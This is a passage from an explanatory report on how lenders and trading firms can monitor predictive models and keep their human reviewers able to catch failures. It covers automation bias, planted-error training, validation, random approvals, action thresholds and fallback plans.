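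The harmless explanations were hard to dismiss because they were believable and sometimes partly true. Zillow did have trouble finishing and reselling homes, and markets were volatile in the years when AXA Rosenberg's clients lost money. An overseer can test such an explanation by asking what else would be true if it were correct. If a labor shortage were Zillow's only problem, homes would sell late but at about the expected price. If volatility were AXA Rosenberg's only problem, similar funds should have lost about as much, and its portfolios should not have held too much in particular industries. Both firms could have checked these predictions with data they already had or could easily get.

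Pressure to grow is clearest at Zillow, where the business needed volume to make a profit. It may also have mattered at JPMorgan, where traders kept adding to their positions after breaching limits. The SEC's findings on AXA Rosenberg and Knight contain little evidence of it, but Rosenberg had his reputation and his share of the firm's fees to protect, whether or not the firm was growing.

Only the London Whale and Zillow cases involve a model that had to predict a changing market. At the other three firms, people had introduced a fault or left a way for someone to introduce one. Such faults leave a clear trail of code, emails and dates, which makes them easier to investigate than a gradual decline in accuracy. None of the five cases involves a consumer lender whose model slowly lost accuracy while its loan officers kept accepting its results, so they are weak evidence about how often that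 happens.

### The models that recovered

Studying failures can't show how often a warning leads to one. When a model shows a worrying signal and then recovers, or when someone fixes it quietly, there is usually no inquiry and no public record. If 10 of 1,000 models failed badly after someone ignored a warning, the published cases would look the same whether warnings were rare or common among the other 990.

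| | 20 of the 1,000 models give a warning | 500 of the 1,000 models give a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad failures after a warning | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a warning leads to a bad failure | 50% | 2% |
| Expected loss behind each warning | $100 million | $4 million |

If a review costs $1 million and would prevent the failure, it is worthwhile in both columns. If shutting the model down costs $10 million in lost business, doing so after every warning is worthwhile in the first column but not in the second. A firm can't tell from the five cases which column it is in, so they support investigating warnings more strongly than switching a model off each time one appears. The $200 million is also probably too high for a typical failure, because small losses rarely make the news.

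Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows what went wrong at Knight can search for the 97 emails that mention it, but staff that morning would have had to notice them among everything else in their inboxes. Regulators also bring cases when they think someone has broken a rule, so their orders probably contain more concealment and neglect than ordinary model failures do. A firm that honestly misjudged a signal and absorbed the loss might never appear in one. To find out how often warnings matter, researchers would need complete records of a firm's alerts, including false alarms.

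## Which training keeps reviewers able to catch a failing model?

Nobody has shown that any training keeps credit or trading staff able to catch a failing model. The most promising practices are planting known errors among real cases and having reviewers decide some cases before they see the model's output. The evidence for both comes from other fields, and most of it covers hours or weeks rather than years.

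### Do people lose a skill when a model does the work?

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths during some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

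The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this difference should have raised detection rather than lowered it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that other measures did not fall significantly. Adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and suspected over-reliance on the AI.

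A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. This table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
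| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the AI was removed, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the rate for experienced doctors could still have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a loss of skill at finding the smallest ones. Together, the two studies make skill loss plausible but do not establish it.

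Experiments show a clearer effect on people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. According to The Decoder, participants in one trial could use an AI to answer 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse without it, though this may be because weaker solvers asked for more help. A loan officer with ten years' experience may be less vulnerable than someone who has only worked with the model.

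There seems to be no comparable measurement for credit or trading staff. The closest evidence in finance is a case study of fixed-asset accounting, which records equipment and its falling value. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a firm that stopped using software that had automated this work. The accountants struggled to do it by hand, which disrupted service to clients, according to the University of Queensland's *AI and skillsets* (2024). The team's later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), warns that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills have eroded. That is a good reason to test staff instead of asking them whether they could manage without automation.

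Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) found in *Generative AI for Analysts* that financial analysts' forecast errors rose 59% after they got an AI research platform. But this measures their work with the AI, so it doesn't show how well they could forecast without it.

### Measuring the effect of repeated use

Reviewers may behave differently after a year with a model than on their first day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They define separate effects for each stage, and these made-up figures for a credit team illustrate them.

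| Reviewers' past year | Model's output today | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | Hidden | 80% |
| Without the model | Shown | 88% |
| With the model | Shown | 84% |
| With the model | Hidden | 74% |

The immediate effect of the model is 88 − 80, or 8 points. The habituation effect, the change from getting used to the model, is 84 − 88, or −4 points. The overall effect is their sum, 4 points. The skilling effect, the change in unaided work from using the model for a year, is 74 − 80, or −6 points.

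A lender might test the model by hiding its output on a random half of files. After a year, that test would compare 84% with 74% and show a 10-point gain from the model, because the reviewers' unaided work has got worse. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing reviewers instead of files. Some reviewers always have the model, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same, so it would need changes to study a deteriorating model.

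### Catching errors without spoiling good decisions

A test of reviewers should score both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they leave alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues. Otherwise a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

Training that seems useless while a model is sound may still be worth having in case the model deteriorates. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 files, and training raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 30% to 60%. They fix 6 more errors, but if the training also makes them override an extra 0.6% of the 980 correct outputs, they spoil about 6 more decisions and the gain disappears. If the model deteriorates and is wrong in 60 files, reviewers with the same training fix 18 more errors, which outweighs the harm as long as needless overrides rise by less than about 1.9 points.

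Attempts to help people rely on AI appropriately have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The attempts helped in 7 studies, did harm in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. Twenty of the studies used novices, which matters because *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing tasks from their own jobs.

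### Telling staff about automation bias

Warning reviewers that a model can be wrong doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points.

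Because every doctor in the trial had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Using it was sensible, since doctors with the same training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with ordinary online resources in a related trial reported by LUMS, the Lahore university that ran this research. The university has since registered a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, of color-coded confidence signals and reminders about the AI's accuracy.

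Making people more skeptical in general could backfire. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with members of the public. Fewer cadets followed incorrect advice (3.9%, versus 9.0% of the public), but they were no more likely to follow correct advice. In both groups, rejecting good advice was the more common mistake.

Teaching people a method may work better than warning them about a bias. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability, such as starting from how often similar events happen, improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The forecasters had no model to defer to, so this is evidence that training improves judgment, not that it helps reviewers resist a model's wrong output. It is still one of the few results in which a short course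 helped for months.

### Letting trainees see the model fail

Trainees can work through files in which the model is sometimes wrong and discover its errors for themselves. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this idea in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. They told some participants only that the aid could fail, and let the others experience failures during training. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. The experiment was too small to establish how many wrong decisions this training would prevent, and it tested people soon after training.

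This kind of practice might take a credit team an afternoon. The main danger is teaching people the wrong error rate. If half of the practice outputs are wrong, trainees may go back to work expecting a bad model. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to under-rely on it later. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling trainees the model's real error rate and mixing the failures with many correct outputs.

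### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer can record a decision on a file before seeing the model's output, then keep or change that decision. This forces the reviewer to read the file and leaves a record of their independent judgment. Asking people to decide first is one of several techniques that reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The researchers compared ordinary AI explanations with three ways of slowing people down, one of which was to have them decide before seeing the AI's answer. As a group, the three methods reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, but people still accepted some. Participants liked the most effective methods least, which suggests that staff may look for ways around them, such as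 entering a hasty first answer and waiting for the model's.

People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when the model is right. The lender should therefore make changing a first decision as easy as keeping it, because effort affects such choices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took more work.

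The extra time depends on how many files the lender includes. A team that handles 4,000 files a month and spends 5 extra minutes on each would need 333 more hours a month. A random 5% of files would take about 17 hours. The sample gives less protection, because reviewers still see the output first on the other 95%, and nobody has measured whether the habit carries over to those files.

### Planted errors

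Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. When a screener reports or misses one, a message appears saying that the weapon was fake and whether the screener caught it. A lender could similarly give its reviewers files that contain a known mistake, such as a model output based on an income of £2,700 when the payslip shows £1,900. It would have to withdraw the planted files before any money went out.

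Planting errors is meant to counter people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later work found the same pattern among newly trained airport screeners. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. More frequent targets also make people more likely to report targets that aren't there, so a lender that plants many errors should expect more needless overrides. Airports publish little about detection rates, so it is hard to know how much planted images help in real screening.

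Planted errors also make it possible to measure how well reviewers catch a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which researchers gave 27 radiologists some wrong AI suggestions about mammograms. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong, while the least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly, so experience offered some protection.

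A small test gives a very uncertain answer. Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 30%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the team may catch one error in eight or one in two. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% between two periods, the number of planted errors needed in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

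where 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%, and 0.5 is the average of the two rates.

| Planted errors in each period | 95% interval if reviewers catch 30% | Chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% to 54% | 24% |
| 50 | 18% to 45% | 52% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 81% |

If the lender uses a fixed standard of 60% and doesn't need to measure a first period, about 48 errors are enough. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to spot and that each result is independent. One reviewer may miss several errors for the same reason, so a real team needs somewhat more errors.

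If eight reviewers each get two planted errors a month, the team gets 96 in six months, but each reviewer gets only 12. That is enough to judge the team but not an individual. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average will catch 5 or fewer of 12 about one time in six, so using individual scores for bonuses or discipline would be unfair.

Writing a convincing false file takes perhaps 30 minutes, though AI can help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used AI-written clinical cases to test radiologists and recommends such cases as a cheap and safe way to study how staff respond to AI.

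The larger limitation is that a planted file tests only whether a reviewer can spot a mistake in that file, not whether anyone would notice default rates doubling across a whole group of borrowers. The people who watch totals need a different exercise, such as a monthly report in which someone has deliberately changed one group's rate of early missed payments from 1.0% to 1.6%. This seems worth trying, but no one has published a test of it in lending.

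### Regular work without the model

Pilots practice flying by hand so that they can take over when the autopilot fails. In 2014 Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

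Similarly, a loan officer may still be able to read a payslip and calculate a borrower's monthly surplus but have lost the habit of asking what is missing from the file. Practice should therefore include whole decisions, especially difficult ones, and not just the paperwork. The simulator study compared pilots' current skills and did not test a practice schedule, so it doesn't show how often people need to work without automation.

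Reviewers can practise unaided without making worse loans if they decide on a file first and then check their decision against the model's output. This wouldn't show whether the team could cope with an outage, though, because staff would still have the output to rely on. To test that, the lender has to switch the model off for a few hours. Reviewers who manage well without it might then trust themselves too much and override it needlessly when it returns.

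### Feedback on outcomes

People need to find out when they were wrong, but feedback doesn't always improve performance. In 1996 Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 results from studies of feedback at work and elsewhere. Feedback helped on average, but performance fell in more than a third of cases. It tended to work better when it directed attention to the task rather than the person.

In lending, results also arrive late, and reviewers learn little from even 20 of them. If a reviewer approves 20 loans, each with a 3% risk of default, there is a 54% chance that none will default. If the risk is 6%, the chance is still 29%. A reviewer who saw no defaults would learn almost nothing about which risk was right, and one who saw a single default might become too cautious.

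A lender can train reviewers on old loans instead of waiting for the outcomes of new ones. A reviewer could judge 30 in an afternoon, learn immediately which details in each file mattered, and then compare the team's estimates with the default rate for several hundred similar loans. Trading supervisors can do the same with past market days. Old cases are limited as training for catching a failing model because they teach past patterns, so it helps to add recent missed payments, grouped by type of borrower, even though they are incomplete.

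### Teaching the model's weak spots

A general warning that the model can be wrong doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. In 2023 Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people short descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. Their 225 participants judged fake reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds. The descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of person and AI, both by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was accurate. This is the only practice described here whose best test directly addresses both missed errors and needless overrides.

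The lender could tell reviewers, for example, that the model underestimates risk for self-employed drivers by about a third but is accurate for salaried staff. An analyst needs perhaps a day each quarter to prepare such a note, and a reviewer needs a few minutes to read it. The note should have an expiry date because it becomes harmful when it is out of date. If a recession hits salaried staff hardest, reviewers following an old note will still be checking the drivers.

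### A one-year program for a credit team

Suppose eight reviewers, each working about 1,560 hours a year, handle 4,000 files a month at about 15 minutes per file. The times below are estimates.

| Activity | Hours per reviewer per year | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half-day workshop in month 1, with 20 minutes on automation bias and the rest on old files where the model failed, including its known weak spots | 4 | A spacecraft simulation, and tests with reviews and images |
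| Two planted errors and two planted files with correct outputs each month | 12 | Baggage-search experiments and mammography |
| 25 real files a month decided before the output appears | 25 | An experiment on meals, with indirect support from aviation |
| A 90-minute session each quarter on missed errors, old loans and recent early payments | 6 | Studies of feedback in many fields |
| Half a day each year with the model switched off | 4 | The accounting case and flight simulators |

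The activities take 51 hours in total, or about 3% of a reviewer's time, not counting file preparation. None of them has been tested directly on credit staff using a deteriorating model. Managers who watch portfolio totals should also get two altered monthly reports a year, although this recommendation is based on reasoning alone.

The lender could start four randomly chosen reviewers on the program in month 1 and the other four in month 4, and plant errors for all eight from the beginning. By the end of month 3, each group would have seen only 24 errors. Even if the program raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the comparison would detect the improvement only about 28% of the time. A lender with several teams should pool their results, and a smaller one could run a joint test with other lenders.

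The lender also needs to watch for needless overrides. The 192 planted files with correct outputs would reveal a large rise, but not the 0.6-point rise that could cancel the benefit while the model is sound. To detect the smaller rise, a second reviewer should examine a sample of real overrides each month without knowing who made them. If more of them lack a checkable fact to support them, the lender should plant fewer errors and spend the time on the model's weak spots instead.

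## How can an institution review both the model and its reviewers?

An institution can review both the model and its reviewers by having several people check different evidence and giving each of them the power to act on what they find. Researchers have tested some of these practices, but there seems to be no published test of a complete review system in finance.

This table shows how a consumer lender might divide the work. The frequencies are suggestions for a model that predicts default within 12 months.

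| Who | What they check | How often | What they can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | Blanks, odd values and failed data feeds | Daily | Pause automatic approvals | Recommended only |
| Loan officer | Files that the model refers | Daily | Override the model and log a reason | Tested in lending, with mixed results |
| Second reviewer | A blind sample of files where the officer and the model agreed | Monthly | Reopen a decision | Tested in laboratories |
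| Monitoring team | Early missed payments, overrides and a challenger model | Monthly | Tighten lending limits | Methods tested on data, but the process only recommended |
| Validator | The model's code, data, assumptions and results | Before first use, yearly, and after a serious alarm | Block or suspend the model | Recommended, with related evidence from mortgage approvals |
| Internal auditor | Whether the others did their work | Yearly | Report to the board | Recommended only |

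### What does an independent validator do?

A validator might rebuild a model from its documentation, run it on loans its developers never used, feed it missing or absurd data, and check whether staff use it for purposes it was not designed for.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for validators to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to get things changed. Without expertise, they have to rely on the developers' explanation of how the model works. If they aren't independent, they may prefer to accept that explanation, for example because they and the developers report to a manager whose bonus depends on launching the model. Standing is easy to overlook, but the employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error understood the model well and still couldn't get the error fixed. Any bank can usefully check whether its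 validators have ever blocked a model and what happened to their careers afterwards.

No one seems to have measured how much independent validation improves models. The nearest evidence is about people who review loans. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers could approve the safer applications alone, but the riskier ones needed a risk manager's approval, and in May 2009 the bank extended this requirement to more applications. Berg compared loans on either side of the dividing line, and loans before and after it moved. Involving a risk manager cut defaults within 24 months by more than half.

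The risk managers rejected about 20% of the applications they reviewed. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 applicants would have defaulted without a review, and that 16 of the 800 approved after review still did. If the review reduced defaults only through rejections, the risk managers turned away 24 people who would have defaulted and 176 who would have repaid. The bank gained only if the losses it avoided on the 24 exceeded the profit it gave up on the 176, and the default rate doesn't measure either amount.

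### Running a challenger fairly

When the monitoring team compares a challenger model with the current one, the results favor the current model, even after repayment outcomes are known. This is because the lender can score the challenger only on borrowers whom the current model approved. If the challenger would have approved 300 people whom the current model declined, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. To compare the two models properly, the lender has to lend to some of the people its current model would reject.

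### What do random approvals cost, and what do they buy?

Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants a year and approves a random 1% of them anyway. If 15% of these 100 borrowers default and each default costs $4,000, the expected loss is 100 × 0.15 × $4,000, or $60,000. If the other 85 loans earn $500 each, the lender gets back $42,500, so the net cost is $17,500.

With 15 defaults in 100 loans, a 95% confidence interval for the default rate among all rejected applicants is about 9% to 24%. That range includes 11%, the rate at which lending to them breaks even, so one year's sample isn't enough to show whether the lender should relax its cut-off. But it can reveal a large mistake. If the true default rate were only 5%, the chance of seeing 8 or fewer defaults would be 94%, compared with 3% if the true rate were 15%.

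The lender can also combine the sample with its ordinary loans to estimate how well any model, including the challenger, ranks everyone who applies. Each of the 100 sampled loans represents 100 rejected applicants, so the lender can give it 100 times the weight of an ordinary loan.

Kozodoi and colleagues report that Monedo, the online lender, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for three consecutive months, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved normally. At a 66% default rate, the 100 loans in the example would lose $264,000 before income, so a lender should start with a small sample and small loans. A cheaper option is the method described earlier, which assigns likely outcomes to rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using it to decide how many people to accept could raise profit by about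 8%.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests first giving rejected applicants a micro-loan or a card with a low limit. This costs less than a full loan, but the lender also learns less, because someone who repays $200 on time may still default on $10,000. The lender should exclude suspected fraudsters and anyone who plainly can't afford the payments, since a default also harms the borrower. The results then won't provide any information about the people it excluded.

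Insurers have the same problem when they investigate only the claims that a model flags as suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can teach the model the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, but giving those more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection. The method worked in simulations, but the paper doesn't prove that it always learns correctly and leaves that to future work.

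Choosing which outcomes to uncover can make a sample more informative. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited records of past decisions may not be enough to determine how bad a model's largest errors are. In tests that hid known loan repayments, uncovering the most informative 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about those errors, compared with 16% for a random sample of the same size. The comparison understates the value of random sampling, though, because it doesn't use the random results to estimate the outcomes that stay hidden, which is the main reason to sample at random. A lender could combine the two approaches by sampling some groups more heavily but choosing at random within each group.

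### Why fix action thresholds in advance?

An action threshold is the level of a signal at which a stated response must follow. The lender should write down both the level and the response in advance, because the people who later decide may have good reasons to wait.

The lender in the earlier example loses £60,000 for each month it keeps using a failing model. If tighter lending limits would stop those losses but cost £15,000 a month in lost business, the lender should tighten them when there is more than a 25% chance that the alarm is real. The manager in charge would lose £1,000 of bonus by tightening. If the manager doesn't tighten and the model is failing, the expected loss is only £1,250, because the defaults will arrive next year and someone else may get the blame. Even an honest manager with these incentives will wait until the chance is above 80%, so the lender will respond late.

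People also hold back bad news about their own work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that routinely moved loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower reported more accurately and disclosed more bad news, presumably because a successor would have found the problem anyway. A bank might get the same effect by rotating the people responsible for its models, but this is untested. *Costs of Job Rotation* found that rotation can hurt performance. When the information is soft, managers can't tell whether an officer or the officer's successor is to blame for a bad loan, so both have less reason to make an effort.

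A fixed threshold invites manipulation. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that based loans on recorded data alone and paid its officers by loan volume. The officers increasingly re-entered an applicant's data until the score passed the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A lender should therefore keep every version of an entry and review files that passed only after several changes. For the same reason, someone outside the business unit that uses the model should calculate the signals that trigger action.

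JPMorgan's managers responded to a breached limit by raising it. To prevent this, a lender could require the validator's written consent for any change to a threshold and make each change expire after 30 days. The lender still needs a way to make exceptions, since a payment holiday or a failed direct-debit run can make a signal meaningless.

### From investigation to fallback

If the first response is mild, a false alarm causes little disruption, so people have less reason to argue about whether an alarm is real. These triggers are examples, and a lender would need to adjust them to its size.

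| Response | Example trigger | What happens | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One alarm on early missed payments | Check the data, the mix of borrowers and the challenger within five working days | Monitoring team |
| Tighten limits | No harmless cause found after ten working days | Approve fewer cases automatically and cap loan sizes | Head of credit risk or monitoring team |
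| Recalibrate | Defaults too high in every score band, but the ranking is sound | Adjust the predicted risks, with a validator's approval | Head of credit risk |
| Suspend | The ranking has failed, or key data is wrong | Stop using the model for decisions | Chief risk officer or validator, each acting alone |
| Use the fallback | Suspension | Decide with an older model and trained staff | Begins automatically |

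Recalibration corrects predictions that are all wrong in the same direction. If a model predicts an average default rate of 2% and the true rate is 3%, the lender can multiply each borrower's odds of default by (0.03/0.97)/(0.02/0.98), or about 1.52. This raises an applicant's predicted risk from 3% to about 4.5%. The applicant would now go to a loan officer under the rule in the first example, which automatically approved applicants below 4%. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the applicants, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly.

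The lender doesn't have to take the steps in order. A broken data feed or a trading system losing millions of dollars a minute can justify suspending a model within the hour. Each step needs a condition for ending it, such as three months in which missed payments stay in line with predictions. Otherwise a temporary limit may become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

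The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions several of these responses, including limiting a model's use and recalibrating it, but no study seems to have compared banks with and without such a graduated set of responses.

### What does a real fallback need?

A lender can't suspend its model if it has no other way to decide applications. The eight reviewers from the previous section have about 1,040 working hours a month between them. Suppose their lender gets 12,000 applications a month, and the model normally decides 8,000 of them without a person. If each application takes 30 minutes to decide without the model, all 12,000 would take 6,000 hours. The team could handle 2,080 of them, or about 17%.

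The lender can use an older model to decide the 9,000 clearest cases, but the other 3,000 would take people 1,500 hours. The lender would still have to find three or four more trained people or lend less. It should work this out in advance and name the people.

The older model has to keep running in the background, because a model that nobody has used for two years may depend on data that the credit bureau no longer supplies. Where possible, it should also use different data from the main model, so that one faulty feed can't disable both. ProSight's *Prioritize these 4 processes to balance innovation and responsibility* sensibly advises banks to examine how each vendor would keep its service going after a failure. A lender whose main model comes from a vendor also needs a fallback that works without that vendor.

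The yearly half-day without the model, suggested earlier as training, can also test the fallback plan if the lender counts the applications staff complete and later compares repayments on those loans with repayments on similar ones. The first test will probably reveal mundane problems, such as an expired password or a form that won't submit without a score. These recommendations are based on reasoning, since none of the evidence described here covers tests of fallback plans in lending.

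### Reviewing overrides in both directions

Reviewers can override a model by approving an applicant it would decline or declining one it would approve. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends a specific reason code for every override and warns against vague codes such as "general". It also suggests that loans approved against the model's advice should perform no worse than those just above the cut-off.

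When a reviewer overrides the model to decline an applicant, the lender can't observe whether that applicant would have repaid. FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants when there are many such overrides. If the lender chooses them at random, it can learn whether its reviewers are avoiding defaults or turning away good customers. FICO sells credit scores and model-management software, and its suggestion is advice rather than a test result, but the reasoning is the same as for random approvals.

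To compare reviewers fairly, a lender has to assign cases to them at random, as the Chinese small-business lender described earlier does. Otherwise a reviewer with difficult cases will look worse than a colleague with easy ones. The lender should compare profit per application assigned, counting a declined application as zero, because comparing default rates alone would favor a reviewer who approves almost nobody.

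Even random assignment doesn't make individual rankings reliable. The median officer in that study approved 720 loans in 2024, according to Chen and colleagues. If two equally good officers each approved 720 loans, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3% versus 5% in their default rates about 5% of the time. Among 24 such officers, about 15 of the 276 possible pairs would show a gap that large. A large difference is therefore a reason to read some of the officer's files, but it is a weak basis for awarding a bonus.

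To find the errors that reviewers accepted, the lender can use the blind sample described earlier, drawn from cases where the reviewer agreed with the model. A second reviewer should decide each case without seeing the model's output or the first decision. At 15 minutes a file, 200 cases take 50 hours. A third person should settle any disagreements between the two reviewers, because the second may be wrong.

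People may be more careful when they expect their judgment to be compared with a model's. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomized trial in the credit committees of a bank that lent to small businesses. Giving committees a credit score increased their effort and output on difficult applications. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, output rose almost as much when committees received the score only after evaluating the application. Those committees had no new information during their evaluation, so they probably worked harder because they knew someone could compare their judgment with the score. The result supports having people decide before they see a model's output, although the trial did not test whether they would catch a failing model.

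### Pay and blame

Paying loan officers by volume can damage the bank's default model as well as lead to more bad loans. Agarwal and Bendavid, in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank where the default rate rose by 24% after it started paying officers this way, although the approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper. The model also lost its predictive power, apparently because officers had stopped acting on unfavorable information they learned about applicants.

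The bank in Berg's mortgage study paid its loan officers by volume too, but it gave risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible for defaults. This could have led the risk managers to reject everything, so they informally committed to approving a certain share of applications. The bank let two people with opposite incentives argue over the file instead of trying to make each person's incentives perfect.

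The Chinese lender tried to change the officers' incentives. On 1 July 2024 it began to evaluate them on both the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months, with equal weight on each. Until then, it had not explicitly counted loan quality. Chen and colleagues compared how several circumstances affected the profit officers added to the AI's recommendation, as a percentage of the amount lent.

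| Circumstance | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support for the borrower | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Sales staff work in a remote area that officers rarely visit | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind colleagues on approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
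| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

After the change, officers seem to have made better use of what they learned about families and done fewer costly favors for people from home. But being behind on approvals and working at busy times did more harm than before. Officers also lost more on borrowers with other loans. Chen and colleagues think the AI has an advantage with these borrowers, and they interpret the losses as algorithm aversion. Officers who are accountable for defaults may trust their own judgment more, even when the model's is better.

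This before-and-after comparison has no control group. The company also separated its loan-approval department from its sales department at about the same time, which could explain some of the improvement. The study left out loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. The pattern is plausible but weak evidence for the effect of the pay policy alone.

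The policy also kept some of the old pressure to approve loans, because approvals still counted for half of the evaluation and the company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. An officer could improve the quality score by approving more loans, because new loans have had little time to default. Comparing loans of the same age would prevent this.

A lender needs to consider how it blames reviewers as carefully as how it pays them. It could judge an override by whether the reviewer had a checkable reason at the time, and ask for a short reason when a reviewer agrees with the model on a difficult file. Agreeing would then no longer be the easier and safer choice. Nobody seems to have tested this recommendation in lending either.

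### Can the layers of review rely on each other?

A loan officer and a second reviewer may each check a file less carefully because they know the other is also reviewing it. If each independently catches 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of the errors the officer missed, together they catch 76%, so the lender pays for a second review that adds only six percentage points.

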